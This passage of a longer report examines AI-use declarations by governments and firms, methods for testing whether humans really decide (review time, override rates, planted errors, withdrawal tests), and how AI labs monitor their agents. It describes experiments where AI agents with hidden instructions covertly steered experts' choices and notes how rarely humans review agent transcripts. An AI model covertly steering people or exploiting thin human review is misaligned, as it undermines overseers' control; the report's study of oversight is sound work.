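A government should find it easier to get declarations from its own agencies than from firms, because it can instruct its agencies and they have no competitors to hide from. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a practice the state Comptroller has examined, according to City & State New York (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. The total alone does not show whether reporting improved or agencies simply had more tools.

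The Dutch government has a public Algorithm Register. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used, and compared their answers with the register. All 70 replied, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They listed 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register.

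The gap overstates the problem, because 167 of the 433 systems were experiments and only 120 were in regular use. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* also notes that agencies do not have to register every system. Still, even if every registered system was in regular use, at least 98 of those 120 were missing from the register. Agencies also rate the risk of their own systems, and the auditors found that this gives agencies an incentive to choose a low rating. For more than half the systems, agencies said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

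When the auditors asked each organisation directly, they counted about twenty times as many systems as the register held, although they had to rely on what the organisations told them. The count left out military and intelligence systems. According to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024), it also left out any use of programs such as ChatGPT that staff had taken up on their own. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to register many high-risk systems once the relevant provisions apply.

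In 2022, the British government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. Its use was voluntary until 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. In May 2025, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, of which 53 were less than a year old and only six remained from the two years of voluntary disclosure.

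PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that the government also added the duty to the rules departments must follow for digital spending. The count has since reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's website. By the end of 2025, departments had published records of all the tools covered by the rules that they had identified as of March that year. That leaves out tools they had failed to identify and those exempt on grounds such as national security. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* adds that the duty also applies to other public bodies that serve the public directly, but the end-of-2025 target did not include them. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the government's March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public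 understanding and trust, which is a separate question from whether they are complete.

A US executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of them had given complete information, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. By the end of 2024 the combined list had more than 1,700 entries. The Trump administration kept the annual inventory in its April 2025 rules, and agencies published another round in early 2026.

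Those rules impose extra safeguards on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees those decisions. But an agency can avoid the category by describing the output as one minor factor among many, much as a New York employer can.

### Australia's statements

Since February 2025, Australia has required most of its federal agencies to publish a short statement about their use of AI. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, could not find a public list of the agencies required to publish one. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, later gave them a list of 92 agencies and apparently regarded all of them as compliant, although one had closed in 2014. Weatherall and colleagues found 30 other bodies that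 might be bound by the policy but could not locate statements for them.

Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a different official list in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* and found no statement for 72 of 173 bodies. Compliance was therefore either 100% or 58%, depending on which bodies the policy binds. Neither the policy nor its accompanying standard penalises agencies that publish no statement.

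Many of the statements reveal little. Of the 110 that Weatherall and colleagues read, 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard instead of describing what the agency does. The Treasury, for example, said it had no AI that people might deal with directly, or that might significantly affect them, "without human intervention". This could mean either that AI has no significant effect on the public or that it does and a person intervenes at some point. Weatherall and colleagues call such answers "literal compliance" and blame the wording of the standard. Another 14 statements did not address human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that use AI. Pan and colleagues found that every statement they studied referred to compliance with rules, but only 41% defined AI.

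A missing definition matters because much government automation is simpler than AI. Australia's information commissioner looked at 23 agencies whose governing laws let them automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that only four disclosed doing so in the information they must publish by law. Outside evidence suggested that two more automated decisions, and the commissioner could not tell whether the other 17 did. As in New York, silence did not prove a breach, since an agency may never use its power to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes one agency whose online portal calculated fees automatically but which denied using AI without human oversight, a denial that could be true if a fee calculator is not AI.

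Publication has since improved. The Digital Transformation Agency now keeps a central list, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, though each agency remains responsible for what it writes. ANU Cybernetics' tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, shows statements from 112 of 126 agencies. Another 11 are exempt, and three have yet to publish. According to ANU Cybernetics' *APS AI Transparency Tracker*, some agencies have published the government's model text almost unchanged. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will also require many agencies and firms to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies.

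### What a labour inspectorate declares about itself

One of the Australian statements comes from the Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal inspectorate for pay and working conditions. The August 2026 version, reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026), describes the agency's AI as "strictly advisory". According to the statement, staff review and verify all outputs and make all decisions about compliance, enforcement and entitlements.

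In the February version of the Fair Work Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement* (2025), the inspectorate wrote that it did not use AI where the public might interact with it directly or be significantly affected by it. In the August version, it limited this claim to AI that operates "without human review". Read strictly, the new wording allows AI that significantly affects an employer or worker as long as an official reviews the output. The inspectorate may simply have adopted the wording of the official standard, so the edit is not evidence that its practice changed.

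A reader cannot find out how many outputs the staff review, how long they spend on each or how often they reject one, though everything in the statement may be true. The inspectorate's register of its AI uses is internal. The inspectorate says it complies with the duty to share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, and explains that it has not yet done so because six months have not passed. An inspector who received a similar page from an employer about its dismissals would have to ask for the records behind it.

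### Use that the employer does not know about

All these declarations assume that an organisation knows what its staff do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the largest survey on this point, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne conducted it with the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Two thirds said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

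The *Work Trend Index* (2024), a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, had found a similar pattern a year earlier. Of those who used AI at work, 78% brought in tools that their employer had not provided, and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Microsoft sells employers an alternative to these tools, so it has an interest in this result. Both surveys also rely on self-reports, and people who hide their AI use from an employer may hide it from a pollster too. Neither survey measured how often hidden use settled a decision about another person, which anyone enforcing a limit on AI delegation would need to know.

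A firm can make a false declaration in good faith. Suppose Marta's manager pastes her 200-page file into a chatbot on a private phone and asks whether to dismiss her. The personnel director can truthfully say that the firm has bought no software for dismissals. The firm has no copy of the exchange, so an inspector who searched all the firm's systems would find only Marta's file and a letter in the manager's name. The exchange might still be in the manager's private account, but few labour laws would let an inspector open it.

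A ban could make this worse, because managers who find AI useful have more reason to conceal it if their firm punishes them for using it. An anonymous questionnaire might reveal that many managers in a firm conceal their use of AI and help an inspectorate decide where to look, but it could not establish who decided to dismiss Marta.

### How Michigan's fraud software came to light

Some of the best-documented cases of automated decisions became public because the decisions harmed people. In October 2013, before any of these registers existed, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the two differed, the system could send the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud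 with no official involved. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The system created some of the discrepancies itself, because it could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. A man who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost his job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks, including the nine in which he claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used averaged income to demand money from welfare recipients, and a Royal Commission later found that it did not comply with the country's social security law.

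Many people in Michigan learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. The notice looked like any other official decision, so a single claimant could hardly know that nobody had examined her case. Lawyers who represented many claimants had a better chance of noticing, because they kept seeing the same unexplained accusation. In 2015, claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and the agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings. The state's Auditor General published reports in 2016. In 2022, nine years after the system started, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit.

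The agency eventually reviewed the fraud findings from those two years. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure exactly what the staff contributed. But staff had helped to make false accusations of fraud against almost 10,000 people, and a rule against *solely* automated findings would not have protected them.

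Michigan's MiDAS errors came to light because they were numerous, each produced a letter, and some lawyers saw many of the letters. Few workplace uses of AI meet those conditions. A warehouse that dismisses three people a month does not produce as many similar cases, and an applicant whom software ranks 200th may receive no letter. Litigation is also more likely to uncover bad decisions. If software dismissed workers accurately and a manager signed every letter unread, the firm would break a limit on delegation without producing obvious victims like those who exposed MiDAS.

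### Why a register may reveal nothing

No rule required disclosure in Michigan in 2013 or in British departments before 2024, and most private employers still have no duty to disclose. A legislature can create one. The British register grew from six records to 125, which suggests that agencies respond when their superiors insist and control their funding.

Some New York employers paid for an audit and ignored their duty to publish it. A penalty could help in such cases, but only once somebody shows that the duty applied. A higher fine would worry employers who know that the law covers them, but would do little about those who have convinced themselves that it doesn't. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, so the city could instead require every large employer to state whether it uses AI, even if the answer is no. Fourteen of the Australian statements declare that the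 agency uses no AI, and a single invoice or log could disprove such a claim.

The remaining problem is that outsiders cannot check some declarations, such as the claim that staff review every output. A stricter duty or a larger fine does not address this, because the agency has already declared what the rules require. Outsiders would need access to the records behind the claim and a way to tell from them whether the review was real. Australia has nearly solved the problem of publication, with only three agencies still to post a statement, but the public must still trust agencies for nearly all of what they say about human oversight.

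## How to test whether a human is really deciding

Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman declares that its staff review every AI output. That could be true whether staff spend an hour or a second on each one. An inspector who could read an office's logs, or run small experiments on its staff, would have several ways to tell the difference, though managers can manipulate the results of most of these tests.

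### Time per decision

The simplest test is to time how long a person spends on each decision. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and flagged claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

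Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx merely matches codes, involves no AI and speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said the refusals did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

This suggests a defence, though it doesn't imply that a doctor read the files. If Cigna's doctors had once considered carefully whether a certain diagnosis justifies a certain test, they could apply the answer to thousands of claims without reconsidering it. They would have decided the rule, though not the individual cases. That may be good enough for a routine blood test, but it is a much weaker defence of a dismissal, where the facts about each worker matter.

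An inspector needs a minimum reading time to judge whether a decision was made too quickly. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, describes a chart of how long Anthropic's staff would need just to read everything their AI agents write. An inspector can make the same calculation for Marta's dismissal. The manager would need just over four hours to read Marta's 200-page file, assuming 300 words a page and a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute. If the manager signed four minutes after the software's proposal arrived, she could have read only about three pages.

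A short gap between the AI's proposal and the manager's signature can disprove the manager's claim to have read the file, but a long gap proves little, because the log usually doesn't record what the manager did in between. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, who is presumably busy with something else for most of it. A manager who wants to look thorough can also open the file and do something else before signing.

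Comparing the time spent on files of different lengths helps a little. Someone who reads the files will take longer over 200 pages than over 20, whereas someone who is only waiting long enough to seem to have read them may spend five minutes on each. But a firm that knew inspectors checked this could write a script to delay each signature in proportion to the file's length.

### The override rate

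An inspector could instead count how often a manager rejects what the software recommends. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *q* the share of wrong ones that the manager catches, and *f* the share of sound ones that she rejects. Then

override rate = *q* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong. A careful manager catches 80% of those and never rejects a sound one, so her override rate is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. Her colleague reads nothing and rejects 4% of recommendations at random, so his override rate is also 4%.

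The override rate also depends on the software's quality. If the vendor reduces the error rate to 1%, the careful manager's override rate falls to 0.8%, although she works as hard as before. A law that set a minimum override rate would punish her for using better software, and she could satisfy it by rejecting sound proposals. A high rate isn't reassuring either, since a manager could reach it by rejecting every recommendation to promote a woman.

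An override rate of zero can be informative only if the inspector knows the error rate, *e*. If *e* is 5%, the careful manager has less than a 2% chance of making 100 decisions without an override, so a manager with that record would deserve a closer look. If *e* is 1%, the chance is 45%, and the same record means almost nothing.

Many firms could not tell the inspector what *e* is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, describes masking, in which good reviewers correct the software's errors and so hide them from the people who decide how far to trust it. In the example, the careful manager lets through a fifth of the errors, so only 1% of final decisions are wrong. A firm that stores only final decisions will think its software is right 99% of the time. It may then stop the reviews to save money, which would raise the error rate to 5%. Azevedo recommends recording the software's uncorrected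 proposals separately and basing trust on those, and an inspector would need the same record.

With that record, she could also check whether a firm's claims add up. Azevedo derives the smallest share of outputs that reviewers must examine to reach a given standard. If the software is right 95% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the files they open, a firm that wants 98% of its decisions to be right must have them open at least

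(0.98 − 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75%

of the files. If the log shows that they opened 10%, the firm did not reach 98% through human review. The formula comes from an idealised model, which Azevedo tested mainly in simulations, so a small discrepancy would prove nothing. A gap between 75% and 10% would be hard to explain away.

In March 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code still asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these requests and, over time, stopped paying close attention. The approval rate alone would not show inattention, because most of the commands may have been harmless.

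Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, cites later figures from Anthropic, in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic published these figures when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison favouring it. Still, *q*, the share of dangerous commands that people catch, is much closer to what an inspector wants to know than the share of requests they approve.

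### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure *q* is a seeded-error test. The inspector places recommendations known to be wrong among the real ones and counts how many the manager rejects. The table shows what happens with 50 planted errors.

| Manager | Software's error rate | Override rate | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects nothing sound | 5% | 4% | about 40 |
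| Rejects 4% at random | 5% | 4% | about 2 |
| Catches 80% of errors, with better software | 1% | 0.8% | about 40 |
| Rejects 10% at random | 5% | 10% | about 5 |

The manager who rejects one proposal in ten without reading it ranks best of the four by override rate, but he scores far below the two careful managers on the test.

Luck affects the result, but not enough to blur such a large difference. With *n* planted errors, the standard error of the measured catch rate is

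√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

For a manager who catches 80% of 50 planted errors, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so her true catch rate probably lies between 69% and 91%. For the manager who rejects 4% at random, it is 2.8 points. The test is much worse at finer distinctions. To reliably tell a manager who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70%, the inspector would need about 300 planted errors for each.

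A manager who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors, so the inspector also has to plant recommendations she knows are sound to measure *f*.

Regulators already use such tests elsewhere. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

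Both precedents have the advantage of a right answer, since the bag either contains a gun or doesn't. An inspector could plant comparable errors in a dismissal case, for example by adding another worker's absences to the file or removing Marta's surgery from the summary. She could not test a close call between dismissal and a final warning this way, because neither choice would be an error.

A common objection is that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this probably makes detection look better than it is. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. For both reasons, an inspector can trust a bad score more than a good one. But suspicion is also useful, because a manager who never knows which file is planted has a reason to read them all, much as unannounced inspections give a mill owner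 a reason to send the night shift home every night.

The practical obstacles are more serious at small firms. If a warehouse dismisses three people a month, 50 planted dismissals would be obvious, and planting one a month would take more than four years. An inspectorate could pool results from many warehouses, but it would learn about the industry and very little about any one firm. Somebody must also stop the planted dismissals before the letters go out, and that person could warn the managers.

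### Deference where nothing is wrong

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says that companies that give skilled work to AI agents usually assume the experts still make the decisions that matter. The trial it describes, which is the source of the 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite, tested this assumption on decisions where both options were defensible.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, to assess a subsidised advisory service for the members of a fictional farming cooperative. Each participant worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended that the cooperative extend the service to every farm or end it. On the way they had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*,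 lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- which of two standard statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by their production

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of the participants guessed that their agent had an assigned preference.

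On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin flip set that option, participants who ignored their agents would have chosen it half the time. The 86% figure therefore implies that the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions, and that participants' own preferences matched the coin in half of the other 28%. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the same effect, 72 percentage points.

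The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent could influence a recommendation without arguing for it. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This left them some room to choose a favourable method, but hardly enough to produce a gap of 72 points from a coin flip. A bigger doubt is whether the result applies elsewhere, because the study used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis.

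Ordinary software may favour one side even though it has no instruction to argue for it. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Firms that use the same model might therefore lean the same way without knowing it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the trial, relays the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus.

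Suppose an inspector had applied the measures described so far to these 50 analysts. They spent a median of 65 minutes on the analysis, enough to pass any reasonable test of time spent. They overrode the agent on 14% of the analytical decisions, a higher rate than the careful manager's in the earlier example. A seeded-error test might have shown that they were good at catching errors, but it would have missed their deference to the agent on choices that contained no errors. As KIberblick points out, reviewers who look only for mistakes cannot find this kind of influence.

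An inspector may also question people alone, but that would not have helped much here. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. They were not necessarily lying, since people who find an argument convincing may well come to think of it as their own.

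People can be wrong about what influenced their decisions even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the neighbourhood or their professional judgement. A manager's sincere account of why she dismissed an employee is therefore weak evidence of whether she or an AI made the decision.

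### Recording a view before the advice

On 77% of the decisions in the trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no view yet. A firm can prevent this by having managers record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation, and an inspector can then see what the recommendation changed.

For judgements on a numerical scale, psychologists measure the change with the weight of advice:

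weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Suppose the manager reads Marta's file and rates the case for dismissal at 30 out of 100. The software rates it at 80, and the manager changes her rating to 70. The weight is (70 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.8.

The formula is undefined when the first judgement equals the advice, because there is no gap to close. Averages can also mislead. A manager who always moves halfway towards the software has an average weight of 0.5, and so does one who adopts its view completely in half of her cases and ignores it in the rest. The inspector therefore needs the weight for each case. For yes-or-no decisions, the inspector can count how often the manager changes her answer after the software disagrees.

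Herdagdelen and colleagues could count this where participants had already taken a side. Participants gave up their position 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Having an opinion protected them somewhat, but less than one might hope.

Another experiment found smaller shifts. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend.

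The ratings that people gave beforehand may explain the difference between 72 and 38 points, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether they do. Sabour and colleagues also designed one option to be the best, which gave participants a basis for their decision, and used everyday tasks such as choosing a fitness tracker. In both experiments, people noticed little. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of those whose adviser had only the hidden instruction still called the adviser helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose adviser also used established persuasion techniques.

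Some people defer selectively. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less of the test but more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output.

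This seems to contradict the larger trial, in which neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Both results can be right, because experts can recognise an invalid solution but aren't trained to resist a defensible preference backed by good arguments. Twenty people are too few to settle the question, though, and experts may differ from novices in other ways, such as how much they trust AI. If this explanation holds, hiring experienced managers would improve a firm's results in a seeded-error test but do little to reduce the agent's influence when several options are defensible.

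Requiring a first judgement could make managers more willing to give up the decision. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, offered people a menu of investments and let them choose for themselves or have someone else choose. People who had to consider the options were more willing to give up the choice, even if they were experienced decision-makers. The study tested handing the choice to another person, so the effect may be different with software. But a manager who must write a page on every case before she sees the recommendation might press for the process to be fully automated.

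She could also look at the recommendation on a colleague's screen and write down something close to it. Even an honest first judgement can be influenced by what the manager has already seen. If she relies on the one-page summary that omits Marta's surgery, she may agree with the recommendation only because of that omission. The test works properly only if she starts from the original file.

### Switching the software off

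A withdrawal test checks whether an office can still make decisions without the AI. An inspector might pick a week at random, have the firm disable the AI, and compare the number and quality of decisions with those of an ordinary week. To compare quality, she would need some cases whose right answers she already knows.

Testing matters because people may lose the ability to overrule software without anyone noticing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that human overseers need. If they are right, an office could pass the test in its first year of using the software and fail it in its fifth, even if its written policy on human review stayed the same. An inspector would learn more from repeating the test every year than from any single result.

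An office that cannot keep up without its software is not necessarily rubber-stamping. It might handle 4,000 cases a month with the software and only 400 without it because its staff have to find and sort the documents themselves. When the software does that work, they might still judge every case carefully.

An analyst may do worse without AI even if she was using her own judgement when she had it, because the tool can improve her work. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI in the Anthropic study had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the gap may exaggerate the benefit of AI.

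Withdrawing a tool can also improve decisions. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. That pattern is a warning sign for an inspector because it suggests that people were deferring to the software when they could have decided better alone. However, six readers is a very small group, and a tool that marks suspicious spots on an image differs from a model that writes a reasoned recommendation.

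An office that passes the test may be able to make its own decisions but never normally do so. Its managers could decide forty dismissals properly during the test week and go back to signing them unread the following Monday. They could also consult a chatbot on their own phones while the firm's software is off. An unemployment office that works at a tenth of its usual speed for a week leaves people without money, so an inspectorate could not run the test often or everywhere. If firms had to record what they decided while their systems were down, inspectors could get the same information from some breakdowns without running a test.

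### When the manager is right to agree

None of these tests settles whether a person who follows good advice has made the decision. Take the manager who gave the software's rating of Marta's case a weight of 0.8. If her own ratings are typically off by σ₁ points and the software's by σ₂, and their errors are independent, the weight that makes her final rating as accurate as possible is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

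If she is typically off by 20 points and the software by 10, the best weight for her to give the software is 400 / 500, or 0.8. Giving it that much weight is then sensible, even if it looks like excessive deference. If the software is only as accurate as she is, the best weight is 0.5, and a weight of 0.8 shows that she trusts it too much. To tell which case applies, the inspector needs to know how accurate both she and the software are, as well as the weight. For many decisions about people, nobody can say what the correct answer would have been.

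Suppose the manager checked the software's proposals closely for a year, found one error in 200, and has since signed most of them after a glance. She trusts the software because of evidence she gathered herself, but she would miss most planted errors, and her review times would look almost as bad as Cigna's. The software has real authority over those cases in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even if she was right to give it that authority.

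Whether she breaks the law depends on what the limit is for. If workers are entitled to have a person consider their case, she breaks it every time she signs without reading, and a seeded-error test is a fair way to catch her. If the aim is to keep people able to take over when software goes wrong, her year of checking counts in her favour, and an inspector would learn more by switching the software off.

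## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An inspector can time a manager's signatures or plant errors among her files only if the firm lets the inspector in. So far, AI developers have given outsiders the closest look at their own use of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals use their own models to write code, run experiments and check the results, and software monitors most of this work. Their decisions concern research rather than dismissals, but an outsider checking whether a person really chose to start a training run has the same problem as an inspector holding Marta's file.

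### What the companies count

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic calculated from a list of tasks that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, of which 378 were the most detailed. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from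 AL0 to AL5. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5, which is full autonomy.

Claude was therefore rating Claude, and the second model may share the first one's blind spots. If its ratings are consistently too high or too low, the 26% figure is wrong, but the steep rise since February is probably real.

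Anthropic does not publish the total amount of agent activity, but its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, which is one or two in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of these, or at most one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues also infer from OpenAI's own reporting that human reviewers see between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal agent coding sessions.

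These numbers count only dedicated safety reviews, so they are less alarming than they look. An engineer who asks an agent for code may read all of it, but the figure excludes that reading. The 50 transcripts are also those that the software ranks as most urgent, so they should contain far more problems than 50 picked at random. Other software checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Still, safety reviewers are unlikely ever to see a problem that the software fails to flag.

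OpenAI also compares how much work agents and people do. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

### Why these ratios stop being informative

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers whose agents do 570 workdays of work each day, or 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday. If the researchers tell the agents to run every experiment ten times instead of once, the ratio rises to 57, although the agents decide nothing new. If the laboratory instead let an agent choose which model to release, the ratio would hardly move, because that choice takes an agent very little time.

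The share of transcripts that people review has a similar flaw. If agents' activity grows tenfold and reviewers keep reading 50 transcripts a week, the share falls by 90%, whether or not the reviewers catch fewer problems. Other ratios are already close to their maximum. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, so that figure can rise by less than 10 percentage points, however much more the company delegates.

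Pistillo and colleagues give an extreme case. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move. The agents generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. A computer verified the result, so nobody needed to read most of the text to know the result was right. The share that people read would therefore be a poor guide to how much control they had over the project.

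A company's ratios can show early on that delegation is growing. But a legal maximum for these ratios would work badly, since a firm could comply by running fewer agents and still leave the important choices to those that remained.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Company figures that nobody has checked are declarations, like those in the Australian statements. The most thorough check so far came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or some 28 weeks of work for one person. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

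METR interviewed about 15 employees. It also examined test results for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

Towards the end of this period, METR staff became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessors.

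METR was asked to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

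When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

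This finding is about speed, which doesn't show how much a company delegates to AI. A company could double its pace with agents that only run experiments chosen by people, or let agents choose the experiments without getting any faster. For a limit on AI delegation, the assessment is more useful as a test of what outsiders can learn inside a company.

The evaluators learned things that nobody outside the companies could have seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

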